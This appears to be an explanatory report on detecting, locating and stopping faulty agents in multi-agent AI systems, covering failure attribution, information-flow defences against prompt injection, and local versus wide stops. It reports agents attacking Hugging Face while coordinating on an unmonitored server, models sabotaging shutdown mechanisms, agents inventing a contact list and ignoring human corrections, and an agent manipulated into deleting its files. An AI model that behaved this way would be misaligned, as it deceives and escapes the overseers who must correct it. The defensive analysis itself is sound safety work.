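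These results show that single-answer benchmarks count some reasonable attributions as wrong, but 0.44 is still far from a perfect ranking. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may come from differences in strictness. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a way to attribute failures without them.

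A developer can check a ranked list of suspects one by one, but a safeguard that must act quickly may have to stop the first one listed. The harm from stopping the wrong agent depends on how the safeguard stops it.

### Locating a fault in an unfinished run

All the methods above start from a run that has already failed. A live safeguard operates before the outcome is known and cannot use steps that have not happened yet. Jiang and colleagues explain that earlier steps help show whether a step is abnormal, while later ones reveal its effects, which helps separate the root of a failure from its consequences.

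An unfinished run may not have a decisive error yet. In the fact-checking example, the run can still recover until the checker misses the invented fact. A safeguard that acted before then would be predicting a failure rather than attributing one.

One method in Who&When reads a run one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake, so its results give a rough idea of live performance. When it wasn't given the correct answer, it named the right agent in 32.8% of the hand-crafted runs and 26.0% of the generated ones. Random guessing would be right in 29.1% of the generated runs. The test is still easier than live use in one respect, because every run in it had failed.

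*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods used before, during and after a run. For runs in progress, the methods predict whether the task will fail. A method's score is the chance that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores for runs in progress are averages over four stages.

| Type of run | Scores during the run | Scores after the run |
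|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks (SWE-Gym) | 0.53–0.82 | 0.32–0.85 |
| Tool-use tasks (tau-bench) | 0.54–0.65 | 0.49–0.67 |

The best live warnings are therefore useful on one set of tasks and weak on the other, and they do not identify the agent at fault. In a separate test, methods had to catch planted faults as they happened, with false alarms limited to 5%. The best method caught 12% of the faults. The researchers treat this test only as a diagnostic, because planting a fault can leave artificial traces.

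Two other recent papers study live warnings. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on the final outcomes of past runs and compares it to a cockpit alarm rather than the black box that investigators read after a crash. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) treats a run as sound until the agent makes a serious error that it does not correct, and as on the way to failure from then on.

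AgentForesight comes closer to locating failures as they happen. *Dream2Discern* (2026) reports that it was trained on labelled decisive errors to audit runs in progress. The same paper describes StepGuard, which assesses an agent's use of a tool before the action takes place. This could suit irreversible actions, because the safeguard needs to judge only the next action, not find the origin of the problem.

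A live safeguard also has to find the fault quickly. Wang and colleagues measured the time per attribution on Who&When, and averaged step accuracy over both kinds of team and several models. Reading the whole log took about 15 seconds and found the right step 12% of the time. The first stage of their own method took 32 seconds and reached 30%, and the full method took 300 seconds and reached 33%, a gain of less than 3 percentage points. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, two to three actions per minute, an attacker could take 10 to 15 actions while the full method ran.

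### How much does further observation help?

A safeguard that cannot locate a fault at once can keep watching. Statisticians studied this problem long before AI agents, for equipment such as navigation sensors. Igor Nikiforov proved a lower limit on the delay in *A generalized change detection problem* (1995), for a monitor that must both detect a change and identify its type. A later summary by Nikiforov, in *Optimal Sequential Change Detection and Isolation* (2002), gives the limit as:

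delay ≈ ln γ / ρ*

- γ is the required reliability, expressed as the average number of observations before a false alarm or a wrong identification.
- ρ* measures how well one observation separates the two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart. It is their Kullback-Leibler information, the average amount by which an observation favours the true hypothesis over its rival on a logarithmic scale.

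Suppose a monitor gives two agents, A and B, a suspicion score at every step. Without a fault, both scores average 0 and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A fault in A raises A's average score by 1. Because B works with A's output, the fault also raises B's average by s. A fault in B has the mirror-image effect. For such scores, the information is half the squared distance between the averages:

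- a fault against no fault: (1 + s²) / 2
- a fault in A against a fault in B: (1 − s)²

The table uses γ = 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9. The smaller of the two information values determines the delay.

| Spillover s | Fault against no fault | A against B | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 173 |

Raising γ to one million, which makes the monitor a thousand times more reliable, only doubles each delay. Spillover makes a failure easier to detect but much harder to locate, and increasing it from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the delay by six.

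Nikiforov's later version of the limit separates the two tasks:

delay ≈ the larger of ln γ / ρ_d and ln(1/β) / ρ_i

Here ρ_d is the information for detecting a fault and ρ_i the information for telling faults apart, each for the hardest case. β is the highest acceptable probability of naming the wrong fault. With a spillover of 0.8, γ = 1,000 and β = 1%, detection takes about 8 steps and identification about 115. For more than 100 steps, there would be good evidence of a fault but not enough to name the agent. At two to three actions per minute, this period would last about 35 to 55 minutes.

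The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The observations are independent of one another, although a later extension covers dependent ones.
- The fault begins at one moment and then continues unchanged.
- The designer knows in advance which faults are possible and how each affects the scores.
- The required reliability is high. The formula is exact only in the limit, so the delays are approximate.

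AI agents can violate all of these assumptions. An agent that deletes a database in a single action leaves no series of observations to average. The evidence can also weaken over time, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. A new kind of misbehaviour may not match any fault the designer anticipated.

If two faults leave identical records, ρ* is zero and waiting longer will not help tell them apart. Waiting does not correct a distance relay's steady measurement errors either. When an agent passes on a false figure and the log omits its inputs, watching the agent for longer may not reveal where the figure came from, but a record of those inputs could reveal it immediately.

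## What could be compared at the boundary of an AI system?

A differential relay can trip without waiting because a power line meets three conditions: its boundary has no unmeasured way in or out, its currents balance when nothing is wrong, and the measurements at every crossing are trustworthy. Some quantities in an AI system can meet analogues of all three, but text cannot.

### Money, computing time and permissions

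Suppose a payment agent receives three approved orders, for £1,200, £800 and £450, and the bank then lists four outgoing payments totalling £3,350:

difference = £3,350 − £2,450 = £900

The check reveals the extra payment without any explanation of why the agent made it. If the bank holds each payment until it matches an order, the £900 stays in the account.

The check has to match each payment to one order by recipient and amount, because the totals would still agree if the agent sent the £800 to the wrong supplier. It then has to mark the order as paid so that the agent cannot pay it twice. Fees and exchange rates cause small differences even when nothing is wrong, so the check also needs a tolerance, much as a differential relay needs restraint.

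The figures must come from outside the agent. The people who approve payments should supply the orders, and the bank should supply the outflow. If the agent reported both, an error in its records could make them match when they shouldn't. Even independent figures will match if someone approves a forged invoice.

Computing time can be compared in a similar way. If an operator allots an agent 8 processors for 10 hours and the machines record 95 processor-hours instead of 80, either 15 processor-hours went to unauthorised work or the records are wrong. But this check doesn't show how the agent used the 80 it was allotted. Deleting a database may take less than a second, which is well below any workable tolerance.

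Permissions can be counted if each one allows a single action. If an operator issues ten permissions to send an email and the mail server records eleven emails, one email had no permission. But an agent can copy a permission, so the server has to cancel each one on first use.

### Why text does not balance

Unlike money that leaves an account, the original message stays with the agent that sends it. Suppose a research agent reads a price list in which a part costs £60, and tells a writing agent that the part costs £40. The table shows the results of three possible comparisons.

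| What the check compares | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages sent and received | Equal | Equal |
| Text sent and text received | Identical | Identical |
| Price list and the research agent's message | Different | Different |

The first two comparisons can reveal a lost or altered message, but not a false one. The third finds a difference even when the claim is true, because a summary does not match its source word for word. A program could look up the price again, but that would be fact-checking, which requires a reliable source for every claim.

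The origin of text can be useful, even though the amount is uninformative. Two kinds of defence use origin to counter prompt injection, in which outside content, such as an email or web page, contains instructions that an agent may follow as if they came from its user.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before an agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES system, which uses one label to record whether data came from a trusted source and another to list who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

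The check runs before each tool call, an agent's request to use an outside function such as sending an email. For example, a policy can block an email unless every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Ordinary software applies the policy, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

With labels alone, a single untrusted email would make all of the agent's later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding such content from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

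1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores them as a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary. FIDES stores this as another variable.
3. The planning model sends the second variable to the colleague named in the user's request.

Text in the emails cannot change the recipient or add a tool call, but it can still distort the summary.

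CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, is stricter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CaMeL, one model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from outside data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks each tool call against a policy.

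Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. One rule rejects any plan that sends money if the recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This rule would complement the payment agent's accounts, which can reveal a payment with no matching order but not an order whose bank details came from an unverified email.

### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

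| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Under attack, the basic agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks, while the agents with checks carried out none. FIDES lost 34 points on average, about 24 from the more complicated way of working and the rest from the checks. A stronger model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other losses are unavoidable under the policy because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

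Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but in a test reported in *AgentSys* (2026) it completed only 30% of harmless tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) first added a full description of what each tool returns, which the planning model needs because it writes its program before seeing any results. They then found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Differences in such preparation may explain part of the variation.

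CaMeL also takes more time and computing. *Kairos* (2026) cites it as using about 2.8 times the usual input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and 2.7 times the usual output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) measured 81.7 seconds per task for CaMeL, compared with 6.3 seconds for an agent with no defence.

Newer designs reportedly add much less overhead. *ToolFence* took 10.3 seconds in the same test, because it sends a tool call to a model for review only if the call departs from the expected pattern. *Kairos* used 17.7% more tokens than an undefended agent when there was no attack. Each figure comes from the design's own developers, so an independent comparison could give different results.

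### When labels spread or disappear

Labels can become stricter as data moves through a system, but they become looser only if someone approves it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how a "sensitive" label spreads among agents during 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central agent raised the share of calls carrying the label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links.

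Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, because each agent saw less of the data. But if every agent has a direct link to every other, the number of links to monitor is:

links = n × (n − 1) / 2

Linking every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Gregory and colleagues found that using sparser networks or giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents could come close to the same result. No arrangement prevented the loss entirely, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified signature could justify a less strict label, for example on code changes from a known maintainer.

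Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each agent separately. A coordinating agent may treat a database entry as untrusted data, then include it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the data as it passes between agents. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with multi-CaMeL. The second channel reduced task success by another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger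 attacks might succeed. Their method covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes orders from one other agent, not agents that share a memory or communicate as equals.

Tracing data through a language model is difficult because the model mixes everything it reads. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tool that reconstructs data flows after a run. On the tool's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its score combining these two measures was 0.928 out of 1, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

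### Running the agent twice

Masked re-execution compares two versions of the same run. In the second version, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model everything the agent's tools have returned but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. If the model proposes the same tool call in both versions, the call probably came from the content the tools returned.

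Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's appointments, and the agent reads the calendar and proposes an email to a stranger. If the version with the user's request masked proposes the same email, the request cannot be the reason for it, so MELON stops the agent. MELON therefore acts on agreement, unlike a differential relay, which trips when its measurements disagree.

The masked version has no user task to complete, so it may reach the suspicious call earlier. MELON therefore stores the masked version's calls and compares each new call in the normal version with all of them. For emails, it compares the recipients but not the text.

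Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, retested MELON alongside their own successor to it, which varies both the user's request and the content a tool has just returned. If a proposed action depends on instructions in that content, the successor removes the instructions and lets the agent continue. The table gives results for harmless AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o.

| Defence and test | Success without defence | Success with defence | False alarms | Running cost |
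|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, original test | 80.4% | 68.0% | 9.3% | About twice as many model calls |
| MELON, 2026 test | 78.4% | 56.7% | 23.7% | Not given |
| AgentSentry, 2026 test | 78.4% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.2 times the time and 2.5 times the tokens, measured with Qwen3-Max |

With two other models, MELON raised false alarms in 14.4% of harmless tasks in the 2026 test, and AgentSentry did so in 4% to 5%. All nine false alarms in MELON's original test occurred when users had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks, but MELON would still unnecessarily stop the task of a user whose list is genuine.

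In a test on office work under attack, an agent protected by AgentSentry completed 92% of the users' tasks when the attacker's instructions were removed, but only 55% when the run ended at each alarm. Both versions stopped every attack in this test. The method was weaker on long tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

Both methods have difficulty detecting false information. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed and found that 73% succeeded through the agent's written reply, which left no tool call to compare. In tests designed to defeat AgentSentry, two attacks succeeded by presenting a false but plausible recipient as an ordinary fact which, like the false £40 price, contained no instruction to detect.

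### Agents with different owners

Comparing both sides of a transaction is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 500 parts and the supplier's agent records an order for 5,000. Either company could detect the error by comparing the two records, but not from its own record alone.

The comparison needs several things from identity and logging:

- a sender's identity that another agent cannot forge, including the person or organisation the agent is acting for;
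- a unique number for each order, so that a repeated message does not count as a second order;
- a record at each end that the agent cannot alter;
- an agreed way to tell which entries should already match, since one side may record an order before the other.

These requirements resemble those of line relays, which attach addresses to their messages and align their measurements in time. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a framework that keeps evidence of what an agent was allowed to do and validates receipts for what it did. On AgentDojo, an agent using the framework took 1.32 times as long as an undefended agent and used 1.37 times as many tokens.

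Technology alone does not give one company access to another's records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who noted that another party may control the logs a human supervisor needs. Detailed logs can also become a form of surveillance, particularly if they contain medical or household data. Their suggestions include limiting access by role and disclosing logs selectively. In the parts example, the companies could exchange order numbers and quantities without sharing the agents' conversations.

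### What an unrecorded channel does

An unmeasured connection makes a healthy power line look faulty, but an unrecorded channel between agents often hides a fault. If the payment agent gains access to a second bank account that the check does not cover, the first account still balances. If an agent copies a confidential file through an unrecorded connection, the original stays in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

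The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had exchanged notes on an internal server for weeks. Comparing the messages they sent through approved channels would not have revealed those notes. Information-flow control has the same weakness if one agent writes data to an unmonitored server and another reads it without its label. A system can treat all data of unknown origin as untrusted, but it will then block more legitimate work.

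An operator therefore has to close other routes before relying on any comparison, but closing all of them is difficult. Costa and colleagues exclude some routes from their guarantee, such as an observer inferring information from the timing or order of an agent's tool calls.

### Which failures this can catch

Boundary checks suit actions and transfers that nobody authorised, such as a payment without an order or an email to someone not permitted to read it. The safeguard can block that one action and leave the agent's other work running. It can do this without identifying the earlier step that caused the problem, which failure attribution often gets wrong.

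These checks do not catch harmful actions that someone authorised. Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete all customer accounts that have been inactive for a year, forgetting that some customers order only every two years. The instruction comes from a trusted source, the agent has permission, and the number of deletions matches the number of inactive accounts. All the checks pass, and the company loses records it needs.

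Harm can also arise from many agents that each stay within their limits. If 1,000 agents may each send a website 10 requests a minute, together they can send 10,000, which could overwhelm a site built for 2,000. A check around the whole group could catch this if someone had set a total limit and could count every agent's requests. If the agents have many separate owners, there may be no one who can do either. Some group harms have no total to measure, such as when thousands of agents give their users the same bad financial advice.

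## Which design loses least when the stop is urgent and the location uncertain?

Suppose 20 agents run a company's purchasing, and an alarm indicates that one of them is corrupting supplier records. The agent has permission to edit those records, so no boundary check blocks it. The evidence points to one agent but could be wrong. A safeguard could respond in three ways:

- Waiting. Inner safeguards, such as a human reviewer, get a fixed time to act. If the alarm persists, all 20 agents stop.
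- Suspect first. The most suspect agent stops at once. If the alarm persists after a fixed time, the others stop too.
- Wide stop first. All 20 agents stop at once and restart in stages.

Waiting is time grading. Stopping the suspect first resembles a unit system with time-graded back-up. Starting with a wide stop resembles zone 1 extension, which disconnects too much and then reconnects the healthy part.

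### A simple cost model

The following model is only an illustration. It comes from none of the works on AI safeguards, and most of its numbers are invented. It assumes that exactly one agent is at fault and uses five quantities:

- N is the number of agents.
- c is the cost of stopping one agent, including lost work and the restart.
- p is the probability that the suspect is the faulty agent.
- H is the extra harm done before the wide stop if the suspect is the wrong agent.
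- f is the number of false alarms for each genuine one.

With suspect first, a genuine alarm costs c for the first stop. If the suspect is the wrong agent, the harm H follows, and then a wide stop that costs Nc. (The wrongly stopped agent counts twice because it is out of service for both stops.) A false alarm costs c, assuming it clears before the wide stop. With wide stop first, every alarm costs Nc. The totals for one genuine alarm and f false ones are:

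suspect first: (1 + f)c + (1 − p)(H + Nc)

wide stop first: (1 + f)Nc

Subtracting (1 + f)c from both shows that wide stop first is cheaper when:

(1 − p)(H + Nc) > (1 + f)(N − 1)c

The left side is the expected loss from choosing the wrong agent, and the right side is the loss from stopping 19 extra agents at every alarm.

Suppose c = 1 and p = 0.74, roughly the agent accuracy that the EMFA method reached on finished runs of a hand-crafted team. Without false alarms, 0.26 × (H + 20) must exceed 19, so H must exceed about 53. With nine false alarms per genuine one, the same product must exceed 190, so H must exceed about 711. The table gives the break-even harm for other values, in multiples of the loss from stopping one agent.

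| Chance that the suspect is the right agent | No false alarms | 9 per genuine alarm | 99 per genuine alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 | 264 | 2,816 |
| 0.74 | 53 | 711 | 7,288 |
| 0.95 | 360 | 3,780 | 37,980 |

The value 0.33 is for the method that read runs one step at a time, which is closer to live use. Poor location therefore favours the wide stop, but false alarms weaken the case for it just as strongly. Anthropic's broad search of past records produced about 1.3 million flags per harmful run. At that rate and p = 0.74, H would have to exceed 95 million, so a signal that weak could hardly ever justify a wide stop.

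### When waiting is cheaper

Waiting costs nothing for a false alarm that clears in time. For a genuine alarm, let q be the probability that an inner safeguard stops the right agent before it does extra harm. If the time limit is the same as for suspect first, H is the same too, and the cost is:

qc + (1 − q)(H + Nc)

The next table uses q = 0.5, p = 0.74 and nine false alarms per genuine one.

| Extra harm H | Waiting | Suspect first | Wide stop first |
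|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 200 |
| 100 | 60.5 | 41.2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 510.5 | 275.2 | 200 |

Waiting loses least if H is below about 20, suspect first if H is between 20 and 711, and wide stop first if H is higher. If the inner safeguards worked nine times out of ten, waiting would lose least until H reached about 1,970. But developers took weeks or months to detect some of the incidents of 2026, so there is little reason to assume that inner safeguards are that reliable. Where they are, they could send a hold signal once they have found the fault, so that the outer safeguard needs to wait only for a message.

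H also depends on the time limit. If harm accumulates at 10 units a minute, it reaches 53 in about five minutes and 711 in 71 minutes. A designer who can't set a limit shorter than the break-even time should choose wide stop first.

### If the harm spreads or several agents are at fault

Suppose the harm is 10 units in the first minute and doubles every minute after that. The total then passes 711 during the seventh minute instead of after 71 minutes.

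Stopping the right agent is also less useful when the fault can spread. If the fault has already passed to another agent half the time, the first stop has only a 0.37 probability of succeeding. With nine false alarms for each genuine alarm, the break-even harm falls from 711 to about 282.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes such a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. Stopping the first agent after the file appeared would probably not have ended the search.

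If two or more agents are at fault from the start, stopping one cannot end the fault, so p is effectively zero. Starting with a wide stop then always loses less if there are no false alarms. If there are nine false alarms for each genuine one, it loses less when the harm exceeds 170. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technology, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping only the most suspect agent would have left the other attackers running, whereas a wide stop would have interrupted all of them, along with about 500 agents that had not joined.

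A gap between the first stop and the wide one may also give the other agents time to interfere. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those situations were contrived, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios. Even so, a timed wide stop should not depend on the agents' cooperation. An operator can instead revoke their passwords and digital keys or cut their connections.

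### What existing proposals specify

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers, automatic halts like those on a stock exchange, for a controlled market in which AI agents trade services. They would respond to warning signs such as a jump in transactions between agents or one group monopolising a resource. The mildest response limits how often particular agents can act, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. Full operation could resume after an analysis has classified the anomaly and any necessary containment is in place. Classifying the anomaly may be easier than failure attribution, because it does not always require knowing which agent caused the fault.

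*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends similar tiers and advises keeping the triggers secret so that agents cannot game them. It also suggests a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, and a clearance period before a transaction becomes final. When a coordinating agent shuts down, it should pass the shutdown signal to every agent it has started, and a limit on each agent's lifespan should stop any that miss it. For faults that cross several companies' platforms, the paper finds no agreed way to halt them all and no clear legal protection for an operator who does so.

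Perez proposes giving a public authority emergency power over the companies that supply agents with computing, hosting and connections to tools. Each order would identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless renewed. It would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met.

| Proposal | Delays | Order of action | Restart |
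|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | None given for the circuit breakers | From limits on single agents to a general pause, with no rule for moving between them | After classification and any necessary containment |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Before market actions and final transactions, with no lengths | Rate limits, throttling, then a general pause; coordinators pass on shutdowns | Return to the last good saved state, with no test for resuming |
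| Perez | Before specified irreversible actions, with no lengths | A plan agreed before deployment, with no fixed sequence | Conditions and certifier named in each order |

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven, none of which sets the order of steps for carrying out a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, lists four measures, from stopping a model's output to shutting the system down, but does not set their order either.

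None of these proposals includes a rule for choosing between a local and a wide stop. The cost model suggests that such a rule would need estimates of the harm per minute, the false alarm rate, and the chance that the suspected agent is the one at fault.

### What a restart has to check

A wide stop is acceptable only if the restart is quick and safe. The break-even harm is proportional to c, so it rises from 711 to about 7,110 if a slow restart makes the loss from each stop ten times as large.

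Before restarting anything, the operator has to find out what the stop left running. Perez lists six places to halt an agent system: the model, its connections to tools, the servers that run the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the system at any one of them is incomplete. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may use another. If the operator stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need.

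Checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's state, restore only what is inside the system. Suppose an agent orders 500 parts, and the operator then restores a checkpoint from before the order. The agent has no record of the purchase and may order another 500, while the supplier is already packing the first batch. The operator therefore has to compare the restored state with outside records and shared files before letting the agent continue. For example, if the AI Village agents had restarted with the empty contact file still in place, they might have resumed their search.

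The cause of the alarm also has to be gone before tests resume, and OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 while the cause remained. Aviation regulators set a stricter condition after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The grounding order set no return date, and the aircraft's return depended on removing the danger, not on completing the accident investigation.

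Anthropic followed a similar sequence in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and pointed to a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and without that measurement it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass and restored access in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

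Restarting in stages could also help locate a fault. The author reasons that an operator could restart ten of the 20 purchasing agents in an isolated test environment. If the alarm returns, the fault is among those ten, and the other ten can go back to work. Otherwise, the ten that were tested can go back to work. Halving the remaining group each time identifies the faulty agent in at most five rounds, and a healthy agent is out of service for about two rounds on average.

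This assumes a single fault that appears promptly. An agent that misbehaves in one trial out of five has an 80% chance of passing one trial and an 11% chance of passing ten. An agent that recognises the test may also behave differently during it.

### Stops that do harm

A stop can itself be dangerous. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can likewise release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control, so operators shut plants down in a set order.

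Software agents can also be in the middle of an operation that is unsafe to interrupt. If an agent is moving customer records between databases and has deleted the originals before finishing the copies, an immediate stop could lose records. It is safer to let the agent finish or reverse the operation, provided that operation isn't the harmful one. Designers can prepare for this by having agents delete the originals only after verifying the copies.

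Attackers can also exploit the ability to stop agents. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A wide stop is riskier, since one forged command or planted alarm could disable the whole group. The mechanism that enforces the stop therefore has to verify who sent the command, and the agents should not decide whether to obey it.

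### Lost service and ignored alarms

The clearest objection to wide stops is that they interrupt service. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. For hospitals, banks and utilities that rely on AI, Perez recommends a legal duty to maintain a minimum service during a stop, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. This would lower c, but the organisation would have to pay for the fallback all year.

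Repeated false trips can also teach people to disregard alarms. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off during a toxic gas leak at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and four workers died. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people reviewing agents' actions can start approving requests by reflex. It recommends capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch. If the catch rate falls, the system should slow down or pause low-priority agents.

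Perez's own data suggest that stopping too little is also common. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. This figure is not a fair measure of how often stops fail, because harms that a stop prevented are less likely to enter such a database. Needless stops are probably missing too, so the data don't measure how often a wide stop would be a mistake.

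### Narrowing the action instead of the target

A safeguard that can't identify the agent at fault can still limit what all of them do. It could hold every payment, deletion and outgoing message while the agents keep reading, calculating and drafting. All three proposals contain some version of this. In an emergency, Tomašev and colleagues would disable high-risk tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes transaction delays and clearance periods. Perez would let the law require a delay before specified actions take effect, except where the delay itself would be dangerous.

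Suppose, in the cost model, that holding an agent's irreversible actions costs a tenth as much as stopping it. Holding all 20 agents then costs 2 per alarm instead of 20. With nine false alarms per genuine one, the ten holds cost 20, and eventually stopping the faulty agent adds 1, for a total of 21. Suspect first costs 10 + 0.26 × (H + 20), so the group-wide hold is cheaper than suspect first once H exceeds about 22, whereas the full wide stop is cheaper only once H exceeds about 711. The figure for the hold assumes that it prevents all the extra harm.

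How much the hold disrupts depends on the agents' work. A research agent may go hours without an irreversible action, but a customer-service agent sends messages all day, so holding them would be almost the same as stopping it. Steps that look reversible can also cause harm. The purchasing agent in the opening example could corrupt thousands of records through edits that are easy to undo one at a time.

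In the model, a combined design therefore loses least for the purchasing agents when alarms are often false and the location is uncertain. The safeguard immediately holds irreversible actions across the group, stops the most suspect agent, and then stops the rest if the alarm persists. If several agents appear to share the fault, or the fault appears to be spreading quickly, the safeguard should skip the timer and stop the whole group.
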